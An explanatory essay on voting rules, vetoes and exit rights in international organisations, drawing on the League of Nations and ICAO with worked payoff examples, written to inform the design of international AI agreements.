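# Veto rights, voting rules and small-state incentives in international AI agreements

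## How voting rules work and why states join bodies that can outvote them

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to take decisions together. Each has a voting rule, which sets the share and kind of votes it needs to take a decision. Some rules let a single member block a decision, while others allow decisions that bind even the members that voted against them. Governments bargained over these rules when they founded the League of Nations in 1919, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944 and the United Nations in 1945. Proposals for international bodies to govern artificial intelligence now raise the same question of which rules to use.

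Much of that bargaining is between great powers and small states. A great power here is a state whose absence would make the body pointless. A small state is one that cannot change the outcome alone and has little power outside the body, whatever its population. Companies in the United States and China produce almost all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so an agreement to limit it would fail if either country stayed out. Other governments would live with the consequences of a technology they barely control, and the voting rule is one of the few protections they can bargain for.

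### The main voting rules

Older international law gave every state an equal voice and held that nobody could bind a state without its consent. Decisions therefore had to be unanimous, and one vote against defeated a proposal. The best-known case is the League of Nations, where Article 5 of the Covenant required, for most decisions, "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" (*The Covenant of the League of Nations*, 1919, UN Geneva's text). Some bodies had already moved away from unanimity by then. A rough but wide-ranging note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, traces the change to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries (*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). The unions' members accepted majority votes because unanimity was impractical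 and the unions had narrow powers.

Consensus is similar to unanimity, but a proposal passes without a vote as long as no member present formally objects. A government that wants to stop a proposal therefore has to object at the meeting and take the blame for blocking it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides this way, and any of its 166 members can stop a decision (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*).

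A simple majority is more than half of the votes. The UN General Assembly normally uses this rule, so the great powers can easily lose votes there. According to Forethought, they foresaw this and made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. A qualified majority is a higher share, such as two thirds or three quarters. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, a proposal from the European Commission usually needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A body can also use different rules for different decisions. Even the League of Nations decided procedural matters by simple majority and admitted new members by a two-thirds vote of its Assembly.

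The rules described so far give each state one vote. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually based on how much they pay into the body or how much they use it. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States held 16.05% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, based on its 16.97% share of the capital, while Sweden and Denmark each held less than 1% of the votes. The effect of a member's share also depends on the threshold for a decision. The IMF needs 85% of votes to amend its founding treaty, and the United States holds about 16% there too, so the other members cannot amend the treaty without its support.

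Voting weights matter even when no formal vote is held. Almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, but many take decisions by consensus (Lockwood Payton 2010). How much influence consensus gives a small state depends on the underlying voting rule. Malis and colleagues explain that the chair of the World Bank's board listens to the debate, keeps an informal tally of the weighted votes behind each speaker, and declares a consensus once the required majority is reached. Denmark therefore can't stop a World Bank decision by objecting, though it could at the WTO, at least on paper (in practice the EU speaks for its members there).

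Chamber voting requires separate approval by each of several groups of states. In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, most decisions of substance need the support of two thirds of members and must not be opposed by a majority in any of four chambers. The chambers represent the big consumers of the minerals, the big investors in mining, the exporters and the developing countries. A few investor states can therefore block a decision that a large majority of members supports.

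A veto, strictly speaking, is the power of one named member to defeat a proposal that otherwise has enough votes. A proposal in the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes, and on matters of substance any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can defeat it by voting against it. According to Forethought, the great powers insisted on the veto, and the other states insisted on the nine-vote threshold because it means the permanent members also need votes from several elected members.

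A reserved seat gives a state less power than a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a 35-member board, with 13 seats for states advanced in nuclear technology. Each of these states is guaranteed a place in the discussion and one vote, but it cannot block a decision on its own because the board normally decides by majority.

Finally, an opt-out lets a member stay in the body without applying a particular decision. For example, two thirds of the WTO's members can admit a newcomer, but no existing member has to extend its trade obligations to that newcomer. An opt-out protects dissenters without stopping the others, so it is attractive when a decision can work even if some members don't apply it.

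### What a stricter rule buys and what it costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) offers the standard way to compare these arrangements, borrowing from economics to weigh two costs. Exploitation cost is what a member can expect to lose from decisions passed against its wishes. Decision cost is the time and bargaining needed to collect enough votes, plus the value of good decisions that never pass. Raising the required share of votes lowers exploitation cost because fewer states can be outvoted, but it raises decision cost because more states must agree.

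Suppose ten states consider a proposal under which nine gain 2 each and the tenth loses 3, so the group gains 15 overall. The proposal passes under majority rule. Under unanimity, the tenth state blocks it unless the others pay at least 3 in compensation, and it can ask for far more because the others gain 18 in total if it consents. Even a state that likes the proposal can hold out for a payment by pretending to be reluctant. If instead six states gain 1 each and four lose 4 each, the group loses 10 overall, and the proposal still passes by simple majority but would fail under unanimity.

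How much each drawback matters depends on the members and on the body's powers. States that want roughly the same things rarely vote against each other, so they have little to fear from a lenient rule, and Posner and Sykes predict that more homogeneous groups will choose one. States can also tolerate losing votes on recommendations they are free to ignore.

A veto for one named member spreads the two costs unevenly across states. The veto holder no longer has to fear exploitation by vote. The other members can still be outvoted, and they also lose any good decisions the holder blocks. Any description of a body's voting rule as "strict" therefore needs to specify for which members it is strict.

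### When a state joins

A government deciding whether to join has to compare the body with its outside option, which is what it can get by staying out, leaving or joining a rival. Write $b_i$ for what proposal $i$ is worth to the state (negative if the proposal hurts it) and $p_i(r)$ for the chance that the proposal passes under voting rule $r$. The state's expected gain from membership is then

$$V(r) = \sum_i p_i(r)\, b_i$$

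and it joins if $V(r)$ is greater than its outside option. Membership fees and the like count as part of the gain or loss.

In a hypothetical body that will consider ten proposals, a great power gains 3 from each of seven and loses 5 from each of the other three. If all ten pass, it nets 21 − 15 = 6. If every member has a veto and only two proposals pass, both of which the great power likes, it also nets 6. If only the great power has a veto, it blocks the three it dislikes and nets 21 from the other seven.

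A small state also gains 3 from each of seven proposals and loses 5 from each of the other three, but its three losing proposals aren't the same as the great power's. The great power's veto removes two proposals that the small state likes and one that it dislikes. That leaves the small state with five gains and two losses, for a net gain of 15 − 10 = 5.

| Who has a veto | Proposals that pass | Great power nets | Small state nets |
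|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Every member | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The great power alone | 7 | 21 | 5 |

If the great power can get 10 on its own, it joins only when it alone has the veto. Giving every member a veto doesn't help it, because the proposals others block cancel out the protection it gains. The small state joins on the great power's terms if it would get 0 outside the body, but stays out if a rival body offers it 6.

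In this example, the great power's veto reduces the small state's gain by only 1 out of 6. The small state could not have had the full 6 anyway, because the great power would have stayed out without a veto, and a body without the great power might be worth nothing to anyone. A small state can therefore dislike the veto on principle and still be right to accept it. Whether small states have in fact reasoned this way is a historical question. The agreement could survive even the rival body. The great power is 11 better off inside than outside, so it could pay the small state a little more than 1 to turn the rival down, and both would be better off.

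An opt-out might achieve the same result with less loss. If the three bad proposals hurt the great power only because it would have to apply them itself, it could decline to apply them and let the other states go ahead, leaving it with a net 21. The small state would keep its 6, provided that those three decisions are worth as much to it when the great power doesn't apply them. That may be roughly true for a technical standard, but it plainly isn't for a limit on weapons.

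The example is simplified. Founders don't have a list of the next ten proposals, and members rarely table something that faces a certain veto. A veto also protects its holder only if the holder can accept the default, the state of affairs that continues when the body takes no decision. Still, the example gives some reason to doubt Posner and Sykes's claim that the underlying problem with voting rules is intellectual rather than political. They mean that nobody has found a practical system that both permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They point to quadratic voting, in which each extra vote costs more than the last, as a solution in theory, though one too unusual for governments to adopt soon. But a great power with an outside option of 10 will reject any rule that leaves it with 6, however well designed, unless somebody compensates it for the difference.

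*Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues that a body's formal decisions cannot stray too far from the underlying distribution of power, because large states with too few votes may take part less or work behind the scenes to undo what the body decides. A powerful state can also have too many votes. In Malis and colleagues' model of a development bank, both the leading power and the other paying members must gain enough to stay. If the leading power has too many votes, the bank's staff have no reason to serve anyone else, and if it has too few, they become reluctant to propose projects. The best rule gives it a large but not too large share of the votes, and the other members themselves prefer to give up some power to it.

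### Outside options and the right to leave

A state can join a body voluntarily and still be worse off than before the body existed, so a long membership list is weak evidence that members like the rules. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, shows how this happens. Some states have what he calls go-it-alone power, meaning they can set up a new arrangement without the others and, in doing so, remove the option of keeping things as they were. Suppose a small state starts with a payoff of 0. Its main trading partners then form a bloc, which leaves it with −4 if it stays out and −1 if it joins. It joins, even though it was better off before the bloc existed. The creation of the WTO was somewhat like this. The major trading powers left the older trade agreement, the GATT, for a new treaty, and countries that wanted to keep their benefits with those powers had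 to follow.

Membership can also weaken a state's outside option, because a state that gives up its own programme for a share in a common one has less to fall back on in the next round of bargaining. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, argues that states worry about this, and that uncertainty about how far their position will weaken impedes deep cooperation.

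A small state that won't get a veto can ask instead for the right to leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models this option with two blocs, a "core" that can win votes and a "weak" bloc that cannot. The founding policies benefit both. Once the body exists, the core can pass new policies that shift some of the weak bloc's benefit to itself, and the paper works out how far it can go before the weak bloc leaves.

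Suppose, for illustration, that the founding policies are worth 4 to the weak bloc. If it leaves without a legal right to do so, it loses 3 through disruption and damaged reputation but gains 1 by escaping its obligations while the others still keep theirs. Leaving is therefore worth −2, so the core can take as much as 6 before the weak bloc prefers to leave. The weak bloc foresees this and never joins. A free right to leave removes the loss of 3, so leaving is worth 1, and the core can take only 3, which leaves the weak bloc with 1. With a veto, the weak bloc keeps all 4.

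Both safeguards bring the weak bloc in, but the core much prefers to grant the exit right because it can then take 3, whereas under a veto it can take nothing. The weak bloc would choose the veto if it could dictate the terms. The exception is what the paper calls a severe commitment problem, in which the weak bloc gains more by escaping its obligations than it loses by leaving. Its threat to leave is then credible without any clause in the treaty, so the core has to treat it decently anyway.

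The founders of the IMF seem to have understood that the right to leave restrains the larger voters. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, quotes an adviser to the US State Department who said that small nations' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake upon any inclination" of the larger voters to use their power without restraint. Exit clauses are also more common in the founding treaties of bodies that use weighted votes than in those of bodies that require unanimity. The paper does not call this link causal, since founders choose the voting rule and the exit clause together. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs and that leaving under an exit clause costs nothing. The right to leave may be worth much less to a small state that depends on the body's loans or markets.

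### Joining is not complying

Joining a body, ratifying its agreements, paying for it and complying with its decisions are separate acts, and the voting rule is only one of the factors that influence each.

A government can negotiate and sign a treaty that its legislature then rejects. President Woodrow Wilson helped to write the Covenant of the League of Nations, but the US Senate kept the United States out. Members of an existing organisation can also refuse to ratify its decisions. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, which documents a dataset on 76 international organisations, treats the final decision, the opt-out, ratification and dispute settlement as separate stages, each with its own rules. A state may lose the final vote and still avoid the decision by declining to ratify it.

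In the 1985 Kassebaum Amendment, the US Congress threatened to cut the American contribution to the United Nations unless members' votes on the budget reflected what they paid. *Reconciling Power and Equality* cites this as a case of conflict over voting power in an established organisation. The United States remained a member, with its Security Council veto intact. In this case, the voting rule for the budget affected payment but not membership.

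In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer distinguishes a "compliance deficit" from a "participation deficit". The compliance deficit affects international law generally, because states often fail to do what they have agreed to. The participation deficit arises because requiring consent lets states stay out of treaties that cannot solve a problem without them. Relaxing that requirement can reduce the participation deficit but make compliance worse. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's appeals body, thinks states are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests, and counts this among the best reasons for consensus. That is plausible, but good compliance under consensus is hard to interpret, because a body that adopts only what every member can accept will mostly ask its members to do things they were willing to do anyway.

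The worked example shows why a state can join a body sincerely and still comply poorly. Under the great power's veto, the small state has good reason to join because it nets 5 from the seven decisions taken together. But two of those decisions each make it 5 worse off, and if it could ignore one of them without being caught, it would net 10. Whether it does so depends on inspection, on what the other members would do in return and on how much it values its reputation, none of which the voting rule determines.

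## Unanimity in the League of Nations, 1919 to 1946

The League of Nations is the usual example of how a unanimity rule affects an international organisation. The victors of the First World War founded it to prevent another war, and its members dissolved it in 1946, after the Second. It had an Assembly, in which every member had one vote, and a smaller Council, which met more often and handled most disputes. Both normally decided by unanimity.

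A sovereign state can sign a treaty that allows majority votes, thereby agreeing in advance to be outvoted at times. According to *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* (1928), however, many people, probably including the US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, thought the unanimity rule followed inevitably from sovereignty, since nobody could bind a sovereign state without its consent. The drafters of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, allowed majority votes more often than the League's reputation suggests.

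### The Covenant's rules and exceptions

The rules below come from the annotated text in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

| Decision | Agreement needed | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisions of the Council or Assembly | Every member at the meeting | Any member |
| Procedure | A majority | Nobody |
| Admitting a new member | Two thirds of the Assembly | Nobody |
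| Adding a Council seat | The whole Council and a majority of the Assembly | Any Council member |
| Council report on a dispute, with full effect | Every Council member except the parties | Any Council member outside the dispute |
| Assembly report on a dispute, with full effect | Every Council member and a majority of the other members, leaving out the parties | Any Council member outside the dispute |
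| Expelling a member | Every other Council member | Any other Council member |
| Amending the Covenant | Ratification by every Council member and a majority of the Assembly's members | Any Council member |

In everyday practice, the Council applied the unanimity rule even more loosely. According to a booklet the League of Nations (1938) published for the Council's hundredth session, the president usually asked whether anyone had observations and, if no one did, declared the proposal adopted. When members did vote, the Council disregarded abstentions. A government with doubts could stay silent, abstain or stay away, and the decision still counted as unanimous.

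Article 15 set the rules on dispute reports, which prevented a state accused of aggression from blocking its own condemnation. Either party to a serious dispute could bring it to the Council, and either could then insist on moving it to the Assembly. If mediation failed, the body handling the dispute could issue a report with recommendations. Once every member whose agreement was required had accepted the report, all League members were barred from going to war with a party that complied with it. If a member did so anyway, Article 16 required all the others to cut off trade and financial relations with it immediately. But Article 15 did not oblige the losing party to carry out the recommendations. It could stay where it was, and the sanctions did not start as long as other governments avoided calling the situation a war.

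A member could leave the League on two years' notice, provided it had met its obligations. A member that rejected an amendment to the Covenant had to leave. Amendments were rare because every Council member had to ratify them. In 1921 the Assembly proposed that the Council should give an opinion on whether a state had broken the Covenant, without counting the votes of the states in conflict. Too few members ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

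### Why the United States stayed out

Forethought describes unanimity as a rule that is easy to get states to agree to but hard to get anything done under. The United States does not fit the first part of this view well. The Covenant reserved it a permanent Council seat, from which it could have blocked most decisions it disliked, but it never joined the League.

The main objection in the Senate was to Article 10, in which members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. The Council would advise on how to do this. President Woodrow Wilson told senators in August 1919 that the Council could not give such advice without an American vote, and that the obligation was moral rather than legal. His opponents, led by Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, were worried about the promise itself. A blocking vote protects a state from new decisions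 but doesn't cancel an obligation it accepted by signing. If the United States had used its vote to stop the Council from responding to an invasion, the victim could have accused it of breaking its word. Lodge's reservation therefore denied any obligation to defend another country unless Congress accepted one in the particular case.

Senators also objected that the British Empire would have six votes in the Assembly, because Canada, Australia, South Africa, New Zealand and India were members alongside Britain. Where unanimity applied, the extra votes made no difference, since a single American vote would defeat a proposal. But they mattered for admissions, elections to the Council and Assembly reports on disputes. In a dispute between the United States and Britain, neither party's vote would count, but the Covenant did not clearly stop the dominions from voting. Under another reservation,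 the United States would refuse to accept any decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote.

The US Senate's own voting rule finally kept the United States out of the League. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and in March 1920 the treaty with reservations fell seven votes short, with 49 in favor and 35 against. Most of the 35 were Democrats, whom Wilson had urged to reject the reservations. His refusal to compromise was therefore a large part of why the United States stayed out, and objections to the League's rules don't fully explain its absence.

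The United States remained wary after Wilson left office. In its separate peace with Germany in 1921, it stipulated that no League action would bind it without its express consent. In 1935 the Senate voted 52 to 36 in favour of joining the Permanent Court of International Justice, again short of the required two thirds. The Court could rule only on disputes that the parties submitted to it, but even this strong guarantee of consent did not win over enough senators.

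### How small states gained Council seats

The drafters had planned a Council of five permanent members (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan) and four elected ones. The United States never joined, which left four of each. The Council and Assembly then increased the elected seats to six in 1922, nine in 1926, ten in 1933 and eleven in 1936. By then there were again only four permanent members.

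The great powers gave up their planned majority on the Council with little resistance. Britain and France proposed the 1922 increase in elected seats, pointing out that the balance between permanent and elected members hardly mattered when the Council decided unanimously. Under majority voting, they would presumably have been far less willing to add elected seats.

Small states mostly shared the seats by group. By 1938 the 16 Latin American members had three seats and the five Asian members had two, while the British dominions and the Nordic states had one each. States usually took turns within their group. Countries outside any group had little chance of a seat, and in 1931 Portugal complained that ten to fifteen members had no real prospect of one. The League added the tenth seat in response.

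### Brazil and Germany's permanent seat, 1926

Because of the unanimity rule, adding elected members to the Council did not let them outvote the great powers, but each new member could block the great powers' plans. In 1926 Brazil, which had sat on the Council since 1920, blocked a permanent seat for Germany because it wanted one too. Germany had expected the seat when it joined the League. The security settlement it had reached with its western neighbours at Locarno in 1925 would take effect only once it was a member. The Assembly could admit Germany by a two-thirds vote, but the permanent seat needed the agreement of every Council member.

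Spain and Poland, like Brazil, wanted permanent seats on the Council. Eleven days before the special Assembly session, Walshe (1926) noted in *Joseph P. Walshe to Diarmuid O'Hegarty (Dublin)* that none of the three had yet made a formal claim. Germany refused to join the League if another state received a permanent seat at the same time, so the Council couldn't give Brazil one without losing Germany.

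Brazil delayed Germany's permanent seat on the Council without having to cast a vote. The Spectator (1926) explained that March that a formal Council session would have caused the postponement the members wanted to avoid. They bargained in private instead, failed to agree, and sent the question to a committee. In June, Brazil gave up its Council seat and announced that it would leave the League. A news report headed *League of Nations* summarised its complaint that the League had fallen under European influence and great-power domination. With Brazil gone from the Council, Germany received its permanent seat in September.

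Brazil's vote was legally as strong as France's, but Brazil had little else to bargain with, and the others could wait for it to leave. Its rivals Poland and Spain did better by accepting less than a permanent seat. The Assembly repeatedly let Poland, and later Spain, stand for re-election when other retiring members had to step down, so contemporaries called them "semi-permanent" members. Spain had given notice of withdrawal in 1926 but returned before the two-year notice period ended. The committee also recommended increasing the elected seats to nine, with three for Latin America, so the crisis benefited Brazil's neighbours but not Brazil.

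Spain had meanwhile been holding up an amendment that would let the Assembly set the rules for elected seats by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly had adopted it in October 1921. It came into force in July 1926, seven weeks after Spain announced that it would ratify.

### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931 Japanese troops stationed along a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to occupy the surrounding region. China appealed to the Council under Article 11, which allowed the League to take any "wise and effectual" action to safeguard peace but did not exclude the parties' votes. On 30 September the Council, including Japan, unanimously adopted a resolution that recorded Japan's promise to withdraw its troops to the railway zone as the safety of its nationals allowed, but set no deadline. Eight days later the Japanese army bombed the city of Chinchow.

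The Council then tried a firmer draft resolution (League of Nations, 1931), which called on Japan to complete its withdrawal before the next meeting, on 16 November. Japan proposed instead that China should first agree to "fundamental principles" governing relations between the two countries. According to *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, the Council's president, Aristide Briand of France, replied that the two sides could quickly agree on the safety of Japanese residents, but that no short deadline could work if the principles also covered their older quarrels. China accepted the Council's draft as a bare minimum.

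On 24 October the Council rejected Japan's counterproposal by 13 votes to one. It then voted on its own draft, which 13 members supported and Japan opposed. Seán Lester, who represented Ireland on the Council, told his government that the resolution did not bind the parties because Article 11 required unanimity (*Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*, 1931). He believed the Council had never before taken a public roll-call vote on a draft resolution. A press report, *No Agreement*, called the result "merely a record of opinion".

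The Council might have had grounds to disregard Japan's vote. In 1925, during a dispute between Britain and Turkey over Mosul, the Permanent Court advised that the Council had to be unanimous but should not count the parties' votes. Although Turkey's delegate made a show of voting when the Council adopted that advice, The Spectator (1925) reported the decision as unanimous. But the Council was settling that border under a separate treaty. The League of Nations booklet records that members disagreed about whether parties' votes counted under Article 11.

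In December 1931 the Council agreed, with Japan's consent, to send a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton. China invoked Article 15 the following month and soon had the dispute moved to the Assembly. In February 1933 the Assembly voted on a report calling for Japanese troops to withdraw and for members not to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. TIME's *The League Crushing Verdict* gives the count as 42 to one, with Siam abstaining and 13 members absent or not voting. Japan's vote would have defeated the report under the ordinary unanimity rule, but under Article 15 neither Japan's vote nor China's counted. That left 41 in favour and none against, and the Assembly's president declared the report unanimously adopted.

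A Japanese offensive was under way in the province of Jehol as he spoke. When Britain's Anthony Eden asked whether it was time to consider the question of arms exports, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia called the suggestion premature. Britain soon stopped licensing new arms exports to both China and Japan but let manufacturers fill existing orders. The United States endorsed the Assembly's findings in general terms but ignored its request for a promise to coordinate action. Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the League on 27 March and kept Manchuria until 1945.

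### Who joined and who left

Forty-two states, usually counted as the League's founders, were members by the end of November 1920. They included all 13 neutral countries that the Covenant had invited, so unanimity and a right to leave didn't deter small states. But Article 10 also promised them protection, and the membership figures alone can't show how much each of these attracted them.

| Year | Joined | Great powers that left | Others that left | Members at year's end |
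|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 42 founders, Albania, Austria, Bulgaria, Costa Rica, Finland, Luxembourg | | | 48 |
| 1921 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | | | 51 |
| 1922 | Hungary | | | 52 |
| 1923 | Ethiopia, Ireland | | | 54 |
| 1924 | Dominican Republic | | | 55 |
| 1926 | Germany | | Costa Rica | 55 |
| 1928 | | | Brazil | 54 |
| 1931 | Mexico | | | 55 |
| 1932 | Iraq, Turkey | | | 57 |
| 1934 | Afghanistan, Ecuador, Soviet Union | | | 60 |
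| 1935 | | Germany, Japan | Paraguay | 57 |
| 1937 | Egypt | | | 58 |
| 1938 | | | Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua | 55 |
| 1939 | | Italy, Soviet Union (expelled) | El Salvador | 52 |
| 1940 | | | Chile, Venezuela | 50 |
| 1941 | | | Hungary, Peru, Spain | 47 |
| 1942 | | | Romania | 46 |
| 1944 | | | Haiti | 45 |

Membership did not change in the years missing from the table. The dates follow the US State Department list, with Ecuador corrected to 1934. Withdrawals are mostly dated from when they took effect. The totals still count Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. The peak of 60, in late 1934, includes Japan and Germany, which had already given notice of withdrawal, so 58 better reflects the League's real extent.

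Seven states held a permanent seat or had one reserved for them, and of these only Britain and France were members throughout. Fourteen other states withdrew, 11 of them Latin American. Three of the 14 gave notice before Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the other 11 did so afterwards. The voting rule had not changed since they joined, but the League's promise of protection had become much less believable. Some had other reasons to leave. Five of the 14 owed the League money when their membership ended, and Hungary and Romania were moving towards Germany.

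### Did unanimity destroy the League?

The Council vote of October 1931 is the best evidence that the unanimity rule weakened the League, because Japan, the aggressor, prevented 13 other governments from adopting a binding decision. But a majority vote probably would not have changed Japan's conduct, since Japan had already agreed to the September resolution and then broken its promise to withdraw. The Assembly adopted its report in 1933 despite Japan's opposition, and the great powers still did almost nothing to enforce it.

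Italy's invasion of Ethiopia is a cleaner test because Italy could not use its vote to prevent sanctions. On 7 October 1935 the other Council members found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and most of the League's members then imposed sanctions. But the sanctions excluded oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Italy completed its conquest in seven months. The League could also decide quickly when its leading members were willing. In December 1939 the Council expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after it attacked Finland, though this did not stop the war. Only seven of the 14 Council members voted in favour, and the rest abstained or were absent.

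Unanimity may have done more damage than the recorded votes show. The League of Nations booklet states that the Council always obtained unanimity when the Covenant required it, but this leaves out disputes that needed the parties' consent, where the problems arose. The record would also look good if members avoided votes they were going to lose, as they did over Germany's seat in March 1926. Japan completed its conquest of Manchuria during the 16 months between the Council's failed resolution and the Assembly's report. China could have shortened that delay by invoking Article 15 from the start.

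On balance, the great powers' unwillingness to act explains the League's failure much better than unanimity does. More majority voting would have produced earlier and blunter decisions, but it would not have made Britain or France more willing to risk war over Manchuria or Ethiopia. It might also have driven great powers out sooner. Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month after the Assembly overrode its vote, and Italy left after the League imposed sanctions on it. When Germany left in 1933, its stated grievance was unequal treatment over disarmament, which no change in the voting rule would have settled. The founders of the United Nations later kept a veto only for five great powers. This addressed the risk that those powers would leave, but it allowed an aggressor among them to block action against itself.

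## A council without vetoes in civil aviation, 1944 to 2026

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, writes the technical rules that let aircraft from one country fly safely through the airspace of others. None of its 193 members has a veto. The United States helped found ICAO, where a majority can outvote it, a generation after staying out of the League of Nations, where it could have blocked most decisions alone. It could accept the risk of being outvoted largely because the founders gave ICAO no authority over the most valuable question, who gets to fly which routes.

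### The Chicago conference

In November 1944 the United States hosted delegates from more than 50 countries in Chicago to plan postwar international air travel. Every state controls the airspace above its territory, so an airline needs permission from each country it serves. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes, limit the number of flights and regulate fares. The United States wanted to let airlines compete with few limits and to create an international body that would set technical rules but only advise on economic matters.

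The American and British positions each suited that country's airlines. During the war, American factories built most of the Allies' transport aircraft while British factories concentrated on fighters and bombers, so American airlines would start well ahead. Canada tried to draft a compromise. Australia and New Zealand wanted to go further than Britain and have one international body own and run the main routes.

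An authority with the powers Britain proposed could have taken flights between New York and London from an American airline and given them to a British one. The United States would have had a lot to lose under majority rule, with only one vote among 50 or so. After five weeks the delegates still disagreed, and they did not give the new body economic control. Governments have mostly traded routes in bilateral agreements ever since, following the pattern Britain and the United States set in Bermuda in 1946.

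The remaining subject was technical standards, where states mostly want the same thing. A government may dislike the radio procedure the majority prefers, but it is still better off using that procedure than having its pilots misunderstand foreign controllers. Being outvoted therefore does it little harm. Forethought adds that the early technical unions could use majority voting partly because their delegates tended to be experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. ICAO kept some of this reliance on experts by giving a commission of specialists the first review of its standards.

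The Soviet Union had agreed to come to Chicago but pulled out days before the opening. It said this was because the United States had also invited Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which Moscow considered hostile. It may also have been reluctant to open its airspace. Neither reason concerned the voting rule, which the delegates had not yet agreed.

ICAO still has little binding power over the economics of air travel. In November 2026 it held its first conference on the subject in 13 years, with delegates from 154 member states. Gibertini (2026) reported in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members* that the conference supported more liberal air services agreements. However, each government still decides which foreign airlines to let in.

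### The voting rules

The delegates in Chicago signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, which took effect in 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with an Assembly of all members that meets at least every three years and a smaller Council that governs ICAO between Assembly meetings.

| Decision | Agreement needed |
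|---|---|
| Most Assembly decisions | A majority of votes cast, with one vote per state |
| Most Council decisions | A majority of Council members |
| A technical standard | Two thirds of the Council, after which a majority of all member states can still reject it |
| A ruling on a dispute between members | A majority of Council members, with the parties unable to vote |
| An amendment to the Convention | Two thirds of the Assembly, then ratification by at least two thirds of all member states |

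No state can block any of these decisions alone. The great powers' protection comes instead from how the Assembly fills the Council. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term* describes the three groups from which the Assembly elects members. The first consists of "States of chief importance in air transport". The second consists of other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, such as air traffic control. The third adds further states so that every major region is represented. The Convention does not name any of the states, so a country must win election to hold a place in the first group.

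### How a standard becomes law

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech and other sounds for accident investigators. For years the usual device kept only the last two hours, so it often recorded over the part investigators needed. Specialists working with ICAO drafted a standard requiring 25 hours of recording on new large airliners. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviewed the draft, the secretariat sent it to member states and industry bodies for comment, and the Commission prepared a final version. The Council adopted it in March 2016.

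Member states then had a few months to register disapproval. A majority could have stopped the standard, but states that did nothing counted as accepting it. This makes rejection very hard. About 97 governments would now have to object in writing within the deadline, and no standard has ever failed this way.

The standard still had to become law in each country. The European Union put the 25-hour requirement into its own regulations, which apply directly in every member state, in December 2015, before the ICAO text reached the Council. The US aviation regulator did not propose a matching rule until December 2023. Congress ordered the change in May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight and the plane's two-hour recorder overwrote the sounds of the accident.

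The Convention allows this kind of delay. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or whose own rules differ from it, can opt out without permission but must notify ICAO of the difference, so that other governments and foreign pilots know what to expect. The one firm limit is that states cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas.

Article 38 gives every member the same right to opt out of ICAO standards, but in practice it protects the United States far better than it protects Laos. Members only have to recognise one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. A small country that falls short may find its airline shut out of foreign airports, while hardly any government would turn away American airliners over a non-compliant voice recorder.

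The standards system is also the part of ICAO that people most want to copy for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) lists common standards among the functions that international AI governance needs, and some proposals for certifying AI systems are modeled on ICAO.

### What small states get

Small states have a real chance of a Council seat. According to African Pilot, all eight African candidates won in the 2025 elections, giving Africa nearly a quarter of the 36 seats. The current Council also includes Belize, which has fewer than half a million people.

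European states share some of their seats, much as members of the League did. ECAC (2026), the European civil aviation conference, lists Denmark, Poland and Switzerland as entering the Council on behalf of three groupings of countries. Iceland and Austria held seats in the previous Council. The second group of seats, for large providers of navigation facilities, is evidently defined flexibly, since Iceland, Austria, Denmark and Switzerland all won their seats in it. Iceland's claim is stronger than it may seem, because it manages air traffic over a large part of the North Atlantic.

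ICAO also trains inspectors and helps governments apply its standards, under the slogan "No Country Left Behind". Since 1999 it has audited how well each member supervises its own airlines. Poor results can lead other governments to restrict a country's airlines. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai carriers from starting new services to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

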